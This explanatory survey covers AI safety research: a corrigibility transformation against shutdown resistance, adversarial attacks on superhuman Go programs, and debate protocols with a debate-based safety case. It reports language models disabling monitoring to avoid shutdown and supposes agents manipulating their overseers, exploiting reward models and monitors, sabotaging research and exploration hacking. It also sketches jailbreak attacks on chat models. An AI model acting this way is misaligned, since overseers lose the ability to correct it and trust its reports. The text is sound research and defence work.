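*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) modifies almost any goal so that the agent has no reason to resist updates, including shutdown. The agent can freely refuse an update, so it gains nothing by working to prevent one. Whether it accepts or refuses, it receives the reward it predicts it would earn by refusing, and it gets a small bonus for accepting. It receives this reward when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, and it ignores later rewards.

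Suppose a robot can walk straight to a target, passing a spot where someone might switch it off, or take a detour to press a button that prevents the shutdown.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Straight, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot walks straight and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour. Under the transformed goal, it walks straight and accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal does not reduce performance as long as nobody sends an update, and that no other corrigible goal does better. In a similar simulated grid world, robots trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while robots trained with simpler fixes almost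 never did. Some current language models have disabled monitoring in tests when it might have led to their shutdown, and Hudson found that describing the transformed goal in the prompt made this much rarer.

The method doesn't need a model of the human, but it makes other assumptions. The original goal must not place value on the agent keeping that goal. The agent's predictions must be good, and the proof that performance doesn't suffer assumes that the world responds the same way to an agent whatever its goal. Preventing an update must also have at least a small downside for the agent. Carey's robot, which gains spare parts by dismantling the switch, would still do so under the transformed goal, because the parts are valuable even to an agent that can refuse every update. Hudson recognises that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect of something else, and recommends additional incentives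 for cautious actions. The extension that makes an agent create only corrigible successors assumes that the designers can list the actions that would create non-corrigible ones.

An agent that accepts every update sent through the approved channel is also only as safe as the people who control that channel. Hudson points out that they could use it to turn a beneficial agent towards private interests.

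### Managing the people who hold the switch

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent with "settled" goals can keep the switch intact and still make it useless. Such an agent sees no value in being overruled, either as information about its goals or as a way of catching its mistakes. It lies beyond the bottom row of the earlier table, where the chance that the action is bad is zero and no error rate is low enough to make waiting better. Anything that makes people less likely to overrule the agent helps it achieve its goals.

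An agent whose goal is human welfare would not remove humanity, since that would defeat the goal, but it might still influence the few people who can overrule it. Clark compares the agent's gain from doing so with the welfare those people lose. Under simplifying assumptions, including that only the overseers are harmed and that the goal adds up everyone's welfare, the loss deters the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would gain by influencing them. If influence gained it 1% of its goal in a country of 50 million people, at least 500,000 people would have to be overseers.

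Clark accepts that the argument fails if the agent loses more than it gains by influencing its overseers, or if being governed by an unaccountable system reduces everyone's welfare. Clark also accepts that an agent uncertain about its goal may prefer to defer, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational. It is an open question whether trained systems have settled goals.

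The argument raises a problem for Nayebi's design. The agent gets full points for waiting no matter how it obtained the human's approval, and its truthfulness score penalises only false statements. It could therefore wait every time and still steer the overseer by choosing which true things to mention. Hudson's transformation addresses the motive for steering more directly, because an agent rewarded as if it could refuse any update gains nothing by persuading people not to send one. This works only if training produced the transformed goal, and an agent that had learned the original goal instead would have a reason to act as if it had learned the new one.

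## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

It is usually hard to check what goal a trained system has learned. Go removes that uncertainty because the objective is to win. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and developers have used enormous amounts of computation to train programs to play it. If long training reliably produced the intended behaviour, the best Go programs should be close to unbeatable.

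In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when the studies below began, plays far better than any human. But researchers have trained opponents that beat KataGo in most games, even though these opponents lose to amateurs.

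### Self-play and its ideal end point

KataGo learns by *self-play*, which means playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions and estimates better match the moves the search favored and the results of the games, respectively. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, each of which extends the search by roughly one position.

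In theory, self-play should produce a policy that no opponent can exploit. Suppose training has reached a policy that is a best response to itself. Two copies that take turns playing Black each win half of their games, so any opponent that won more than half against the policy would be a better response to it than the policy itself, which contradicts the assumption. Two such copies form a Nash equilibrium, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs that idealised forms of self-play converge to one.

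Real training takes small steps from the current policy and stops when the budget runs out. It can also cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always adapts to the latest opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never reaches the equilibrium of choosing each at random a third of the time. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in Go as players get stronger. If so, a program that beats professionals should also beat anyone who loses to amateurs.

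### How to estimate exploitability

A policy's *exploitability* is the average result a best-responding opponent gets against it, minus the result of equilibrium play. If a win in Go scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the players swap colours, equilibrium play averages 0, so exploitability lies between 0 and 1.

In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response exactly by working through every situation. Go has about 10^172 possible states, too many for this. Researchers instead freeze the policy, train a new program solely to beat it, and measure the new program's average score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If the new program wins 97% of games, it averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the policy's exploitability is at least 0.94.

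The trained opponent's win rate is only a lower bound on how often the Go program can be beaten, because a better opponent might exist. If the trained opponent wins 30% of its games, we learn almost nothing about how often the best opponent would win, since the training may have failed. The search for the smallest change that makes a vehicle's controller fail has the same limitation, because a smaller change might exist.

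Beating a program by training a stronger one for longer would not reveal a specific weakness, so Wang and colleagues also measured how much computation their attacking programs needed and whether those programs could beat other opponents.

### The attacks on KataGo

Their attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Each attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. A new attacker would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so training began against early versions of KataGo that used little search and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

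Training the first attacker took about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Because the result could be dismissed as a quirk of those rules, Wang and colleagues then blocked such passes and trained another attacker.

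The new attacker, published in 2023, won more than 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of games.

The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo fails to respond until it is too late. A human can easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. Amateurs beat the attacking program, and human experts learned its method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

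### Three defences and what they achieved

The ring attack seemed easy to fix because people can explain it to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences.

One defence, which KataGo's developer had already begun, is to start a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The share was 0.08% in December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker against the defended program, using 8% as much computation as the defence had, it won 92% of games. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The developer added positions from the newer attacks to training in February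 2024, but a further retrained attacker still beat the May 2024 version.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on. To test the final version, they trained a fresh attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet discovered the ring trick. It found a new variant of the trick and won 81% of games, with under 5% of the defender's computation.

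The third defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so it might struggle to judge a large ring, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program that reached roughly the level of top human players, but a retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games.

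| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of the program's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023 | Two-stone attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
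| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh ring attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker from which training started. The 467% is so high mainly because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, against more than 41,000 for the May 2024 KataGo. The 5% may make the nine-round defence look worse than it was, because the defender's total includes all of KataGo's training before the nine rounds. Subtracting that earlier training leaves about 6,600 GPU-days for the defence itself, and the fresh attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are about 21% of that.

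The nine rounds also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended 2022 version beat the final defended version in 66% of games.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and there seems to be no comparable public test of later ones. They may do better, since the developer has added positions from known attacks before.

Tseng and colleagues also asked whether a person could have done better than the defended programs. They call a program *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer, could not reliably improve the outcome. None of the programs passed, because an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time. An amateur still might not be able to supervise KataGo, because without the observer they would have to notice the danger themselves, as a driver supervising Autopilot must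 notice a stopped lorry.

### Why self-play might miss a simple trick

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since two different types of network had the same weakness. A program that trains only against itself may explore too little. If neither copy recognises that a ring is in danger, neither tries to capture one, so training doesn't correct the mistake. The policy can then look like a best response to itself, because training searches for better responses only among similar strategies.

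This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The defended programs trained on many games that featured rings, yet they still failed when the attacker changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Exposure wasn't enough, and the networks seem to have learned particular shapes rather than the general idea. Tseng and colleagues say that the cause could be self-play of this kind or deep learning more generally. Testing which it is would require training a comparably strong Go program by a different method and attacking it in the same way.

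### What an attack costs

Some of these results are encouraging for defenders. Once an attack is known, training KataGo to resist it takes relatively little computation. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find attacks with less computation. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that might help by searching for situations in which a policy does badly, without training an opponent.

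More search also helps, though unevenly. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program went from 512 to 4,096 visits per move, and further training did not raise it. The original attacker had become effective against heavy search much faster, so the defence did increase the training needed for this kind of attack. The defence did not help at 256 visits, where the fresh attacker was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had against the undefended program. The attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games against a program using 65,536 visits.

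All the attackers also faced an opponent that never changed, and they could query it as often as they liked. A company that limits queries and updates its model in response to attacks would be harder to exploit. Making attacks harder to find is weak protection, however, if everyone else can copy an attack once one person has found it. Human experts have reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand.

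### Evidence from other games

KataGo may not be the only program with such weaknesses. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports a test, first published in 2024, on the fighting game Street Fighter II. It covered a policy trained against the game's built-in opponent and policies from five methods of training two players against each other, including the league method that DeepMind developed for the strategy game StarCraft II. A newly trained opponent won between 88% and 100% of matches against each frozen policy.

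The league method produced the highest-rated policy, yet the trained opponent beat its policies 94% of the time. A good record against other players is therefore weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. But these policies were far from superhuman. The built-in opponent and people using simple tactics could beat most of them, so their weaknesses are less surprising than KataGo's.

Other methods aim directly for equilibrium play and do reduce exploitability. Ding's Nash-DQN, for example, calculates an equilibrium of the estimated payoffs at each step of the game. In an Atari boxing game, a trained opponent earned about 99 points against an ordinary self-play policy and about −90 against Nash-DQN.

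The true exploitability must be at least 0, not −90, because an opponent in a symmetric game can always break even on average by copying the policy. The opponent's training failed to find even a break-even strategy. Nash-DQN's policy was harder to exploit than the self-play policy, but how much a better opponent could win is unknown. In basketball, another of the games, longer training did produce an opponent that could exploit Nash-DQN.

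Exact exploitability figures are available only for smaller games. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new self-play method on three games with hidden information, in each of which players can face tens of millions of distinguishable situations. The method's policies were more than 15% less exploitable than those of carefully tuned alternatives, but they remained exploitable. Fan and Farina note that no general theorem guarantees convergence for their method, or for the widely used ones it builds on, when neural networks represent the policy.

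Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove a convergence theorem for an idealised method that has to work through the whole game and solve a series of subproblems until each converges. The program they trained replaces several of these steps with approximations, including a limited number of updates per subproblem, and they state that the guarantee doesn't carry over. The trained program's measured exploitability was comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods, but the theorem doesn't show that it is safe from exploitation.

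Repeated attack and defence has also had mixed results outside games. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a chat model together with a second model that writes prompts to get past its refusals. This defence mainly targeted readable prompts. After training, an automated attack that rewrites requests in readable language succeeded 7.2% of the time, down from 45.0%. An attack that searches for effective, often meaningless strings of characters still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%.

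In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents wrote attacks and defences for driving and humanoid robot software over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences, the defenders partly recovered, and some failures persisted throughout. Each robot had only one run, so it is hard to say how typical these results are.

### The gap between a policy and its objective

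KataGo's objective was exactly what its developers wanted, so a better objective would not have prevented the ring attack. Other systems trained on the right objective could have similar weaknesses, because training improves a policy on the situations it encounters, and a weakness that hardly ever comes up in training has almost no effect on the average score.

As a made-up example, suppose a dangerous ring decides one self-play game in 100,000. Handling rings perfectly would then raise the program's win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, far too little to notice. But an opponent who steers every game towards a ring would win nearly all of them. Similarly, a model trained to be honest or to accept shutdown could behave well almost everywhere and still fail badly in rare situations that somebody can bring about.

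The proofs about idealised self-play show that this gap is not inevitable, and the newer methods show that it can shrink. A few games also don't prove that every trained policy has a weakness as bad as KataGo's. But Go was a favourable case, with an exact objective, a limited set of moves and a training process that already involved an opponent. A chat model has none of these advantages, and users have already found it easy to get around its refusals by rewording requests.

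The gap matters most when something searches for it. KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, but many plans for making AI safe create something that searches for such gaps. These plans rely on a *helper model* that judges or watches a more capable main model. For example, a reward model scores the main model's replies during training, and a monitor flags suspicious actions.

A main model trained to get high scores from a frozen reward model is in much the same position as the Go attackers. It produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. It need not intend to deceive. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to one bad reply in 100,000 and training samples 10 million replies, about 100 bad replies score highly. Each makes similar replies more likely, so the number grows as training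 continues. The Go attackers succeeded with a small fraction of their target's computation, whereas a main model often has more computation than its reward model.

Developers can reduce this risk by retraining the helper on the mistakes they find, as in the nine rounds, though a new attacker may still find others. They can also use a ratio limit to restrict how far the main model moves from a trusted one, which keeps wrongly approved replies rare if the trusted model almost never produces them. A third option is to keep a monitor's verdicts out of training, so that the main model gets no feedback on how to evade the monitor. The main model will then run into the monitor's errors only by chance, unless it can work out for itself what the monitor would miss.

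## AI debate: theorems that make honesty the winning strategy

A reward model or monitor that is weaker than the system it checks will have blind spots, which the system can find during training. *AI debate* adds a second system, as strong as the first, to point out mistakes. The two systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards whichever one the judge picks. Researchers want rules under which honesty wins, even on questions the judge could not answer alone. Since 2018 they have proved theorems about when this works, and most of the newer rules still work when an assumption that earlier rules relied on does not hold.

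### The original game and perfect play

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska. The other, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind. The debate follows one line of argument of many possible ones, as a game of Go follows one line of play. If both players are strong, even a novice can learn something about the opening move from who won.

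"AI safety via debate" proves that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge that can do only fairly quick calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes many problems that seem to need an astronomical amount of time to solve directly. For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number, then splits that total into a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. Bob picks out a wrong one, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests.

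To play perfectly here, Bob must know which half is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system can play perfectly. They hope that debaters close to perfect play would be honest and only miss some arguments, but call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe a way training could go wrong. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One then goes back to lying and wins. The success of self-play at Go encouraged them, but the later attacks on KataGo weaken that evidence.

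"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to one false answer in advance. The players chose pixels using a search that could query the judge freely, so the experiment tested the rules under near-perfect play. It did not test whether training would produce honest debaters.

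### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in both roles, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

For example, let x be the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the range where the smaller factor could lie into two parts and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong but not which part to challenge. If he guesses and there are a million candidates for the factor, he has to guess right 20 times in a row as the range keeps halving, which happens about once in a million debates. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she needs no special skill to lie this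 way.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were more worrying. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a plausible sub-claim that supports the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, then defends it the same way. After many such steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

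The judge then sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who insists it has a mistake somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the first debater were honest and the critic were lying. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough that the debaters could find even a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it.

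### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps the argument small enough to check. Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob checks every step and points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step, even if the argument has 10,000.

The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computation. The guarantee holds on every question and against every opposing strategy, so it doesn't depend on the debaters reaching an equilibrium.

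A second version allows for human judges who disagree. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would give a particular answer. Suppose she is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and says that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version requires an argument in which shifting the judge's probabilities by at most d shifts the probability of the final answer by less than K × d. When K is small, many slight misjudgements can't add up to a wrong conclusion. A 1,000-step argument that fails if any step fails has a K in the hundreds, because shifting every step by 0.1% can change the outcome by 63%, as calculated in the first section.

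The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. The constants are large, though. For K = 1, the protocol has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's stated probability, and it prescribes about 20 million judgements to do so. The constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical version could probably use far fewer judgements.

The more serious limit is that the complete argument must be short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may have learned a shortcut from its entire training data, and a version of the argument that a person could check might be as long as that data. Alice could instead write a short outline and expand only the step that Bob challenges. But if the outline contains questions that neither debater can answer, Alice can get exactly one of them wrong, and Bob again has to guess which.

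### Estimating where the error is

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps these short outlines but makes Bob's job easier. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to pursue and bets on whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns points for exposing inconsistencies between his estimates at successive levels, and the judge's answer decides the last level.

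Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Whichever one Alice picks, she can't show that his estimate is far off, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

But Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If her conclusion requires all of 100 sub-claims to be true, he can claim that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Every estimate is nearly right, yet together they imply that her conclusion is false. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if she has a *stable* argument, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × e, where ρ is a small number such as 4. Without one, she can lose, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept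 false claims.

The first version of this paper, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found the error and became coauthors, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. Any safety case that cited the theorem before the revision would have relied on a mistaken proof.

The corrected theorem concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader (here Alice) commits to the strategy that will do best for her once the follower (Bob) sees it and plays his best response. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who holds down her winnings, but different strategies may require different Bobs. A Bob trained against last month's Alice might therefore fail against this month's, much as the defended versions of KataGo failed against fresh attackers.

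The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It constructs him by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it on the questions debate is meant for. Bob's size also grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per level. This factor is 1,536 for three sub-claims and about 11 billion for ten.

Unlike the 2018 theorem, this one includes a limit on how imperfect the debaters' play can be. With ρ = 4 and three levels of sub-claims, guaranteeing that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly requires each debater to be within about 0.00004 points of its best possible result, on a scale from roughly −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues' attacker gained 0.94 points against KataGo on a similar scale. For all but about 0.004% of questions, Alice must also have a stable argument that she can fully answer.

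The 95% is an average over questions, and the theorem does not limit which questions fall in the other 5%. They could all be about one subject, such as the safety of a particular chemical.

### Checking a random piece of evidence

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a protocol that handles the same class of stable arguments without the averages or the Stackelberg equilibrium. It works as follows:

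1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. A rule agreed in advance, such as majority vote, must turn these answers into her original claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a set limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice splits it in turn.
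4. At the lowest level the judge answers the remaining question directly, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

In their example, Alice claims that most papers in a field support some statistical assumption. She says that two thirds of the papers support it. If her overall claim is false, at most half really do, so she must be lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she listed as supporting her, and the chance that he picks a lie is at least

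(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need to know which papers she lied about, so hiding the lies where neither can find them doesn't help her.

Suppose there are three levels, each with the same chance. A single run catches a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. An honest Alice never loses a run, so one loss is enough to expose a lie. After 293 independent runs, the chance of at least one loss is 99%:

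1 − (63/64)^293 ≈ 0.99

The judge answers one question per run, for a total of 293. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, answers.

If Alice claims that just 50 of 99 papers support her, one lie is enough to make her claim of a majority false. Bob would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding that lie, and with three such levels the chance of catching it in a single run would be 1 in 125,000. The sensitivity check is meant to reject arguments like this. The table shows how quickly the expected number of runs needed to catch a lie falls as Alice's claimed majority grows, assuming the same majority at all three levels.

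| Papers out of 99 that Alice says support her | Fewest lies if her claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | Runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | about 576,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | about 3,500 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | about 750 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | about 270 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | about 110 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 34 |

For rules other than majority vote, Li and colleagues use a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights to make their overall sum as small as possible. That smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, which plays the same role as ρ in prover-estimator debate. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the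 sum is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob then picks one sub-claim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. The block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. Her claim at the next level is then false too, and the argument repeats. Over d levels, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

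Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters on every question, once they repeat the protocol enough times. Whatever the other debater does, Alice wins if she is honest and has a suitable argument, and Bob catches a false claim if he follows the sampling rule.

### Why better rules can't rescue delicate arguments

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose that every level of an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and that the questions at the lowest level are all different. To reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, any checker needs at least

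(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

answers from the judge. For ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, this is 63 answers, compared with 293 for their protocol. At ρ = 50 it is 122,500.

The proof starts with a true claim and reverses a small set of the judge's answers so that the conclusion becomes false. A checker can detect the change only by asking one of the questions whose answers were reversed. When the argument is sensitive, there is always such a set that the checker is unlikely to ask about, even if an honest Bob helps the judge and the checker can see the whole argument.

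The extreme case is a long proof that fails if any one step is wrong. If a conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer verify the mathematical parts of an argument and keeping debate for evidence that involves human judgement. Adding redundant evidence also helps, as the table shows, but only if such evidence exists.

The lower bound applies when the judge is treated as a black box, so theorists could avoid it if they knew more about the structure of the judge's answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does this for judges whose answers follow a certain kind of simple formula, though a person's judgement is unlikely to fit one.

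Chen and colleagues also do without the second debater. They doubt that two AI systems would have equal abilities and that one of them would be truthful, so in their protocols a single AI proves its answer to the judge. One version works only if the answer stays the same when any small fraction of the judge's responses is wrong. If errors in any 1% of responses leave the answer unchanged, the judge has to check at most a few hundred responses, up to constants the theorem leaves open. The whole computation must be written down in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her argument during the debate.

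### What the dominant-strategy theorem still assumes

The judge in Li and colleagues' model gives a fixed yes or no to each question, and the correct answer is by definition whatever follows from those responses, so if people share a false belief, the protocol will reproduce it.

If the judge misjudges a random 1% of questions, an honest Alice who must win all 293 runs succeeds only about 5% of the time. We could instead allow a few losses and look at Alice's loss rate, which in the three-level example would be 1% if she is honest and at least 2.5% if she is dishonest. Telling these rates apart with 99% confidence would take roughly 1,500 runs. Extra runs wouldn't help if Alice had learned which questions the judge tends to get wrong, since she could build her arguments from those.

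Alice also needs a stable argument in which she can answer every sub-question. Without one, she loses even when her claim is true. The agreed rule must also be right. In the example, a majority of papers decides whether her claim is true only if Alice has listed all the relevant ones, so someone must be able to notice if she leaves out papers that contradict her.

The theorem assumes less about how the debaters behave. It covers every strategy Alice could use, so a badly trained Alice makes the protocol less useful but can't weaken the check on false claims. Bob, however, must follow his sampling rule. If he is a learned policy whose choices differ from the rule by a total variation of up to δ at each level, his chance of finding a lie there is at least 1/ρ − δ. With ρ = 4 and δ = 5%, the guaranteed chance that a three-level run catches a false claim drops from 1 in 64 to 1 in 125, and 99%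 confidence takes 574 runs. At δ = 25% the guarantee disappears, because Bob might never check the papers that Alice lies about. For a simple rule like majority vote, an ordinary program could remove this risk by doing the sampling.

Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters have some freedom in what they say. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse the 2023 protocol in which Alice states a probability at each step. The judge rejects only probabilities that are clearly wrong, so Alice can shift many of them slightly without reducing her chance of winning. Holland and colleagues prove that these shifts can pass the judge information unrelated to the question, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose a check for shifts that persist over several rounds, which limits this leak but requires more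 work from the judge. The check doesn't restrict which true arguments a debater selects or their order.

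## Debate training with real models, and a safety case built on it

The debate theorems describe what happens when debaters play well. A developer relying on one of them would also have to show that training produced debaters that play well, and that the mistakes they still make do little harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out this full argument for the UK AI Security Institute in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, and marked where evidence is missing.

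The imagined system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works on it for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

The developers train the agent through debate, preferably with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator protocol. While the agent is in use, they hold a debate about each of its actions and regularly retrain the model on the results, a practice called *online training*. A "checker" version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

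The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

An equilibrium is *local* if neither debater can gain by changing its policy slightly, and *global* if no change of any size would help.

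### Reaching the equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues would support the equilibrium claim with a proof that good enough debaters of realistic size exist, and with training curves showing that further training brings little improvement. Neither shows that training found the global equilibrium. As evidence that it could, they point out that a computer can quickly solve games of this type when they are small enough to write out as a table. They call this evidence weak, because debate is far too large for a table. They also have no good evidence that training would avoid settling in a poor local equilibrium.

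They guess that the main obstacle is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a model tries a strategy once in a million answers and training uses 100,000 answers, the strategy has about a 10% chance of appearing at all. A model that understood this could make the chance even smaller. For example, Bob might recognise a certain kind of lie but never point it out, so training would never reinforce pointing it out, even though doing so would win debates.

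The argument therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up much higher rewards. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get one and call this a major gap. They suggest several approaches:

- train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring;
- sample a trusted model many times, and use its best attempts to estimate what the debater should be able to achieve;
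- look inside the network for signs that some additional training data would change its behaviour a great deal;
- freeze Alice's policy, continue training Bob, and see whether Alice's reward falls.

They are fairly optimistic, partly because an evaluator has to find out whether the model is giving up reward, which is easier to define than whether it is scheming.

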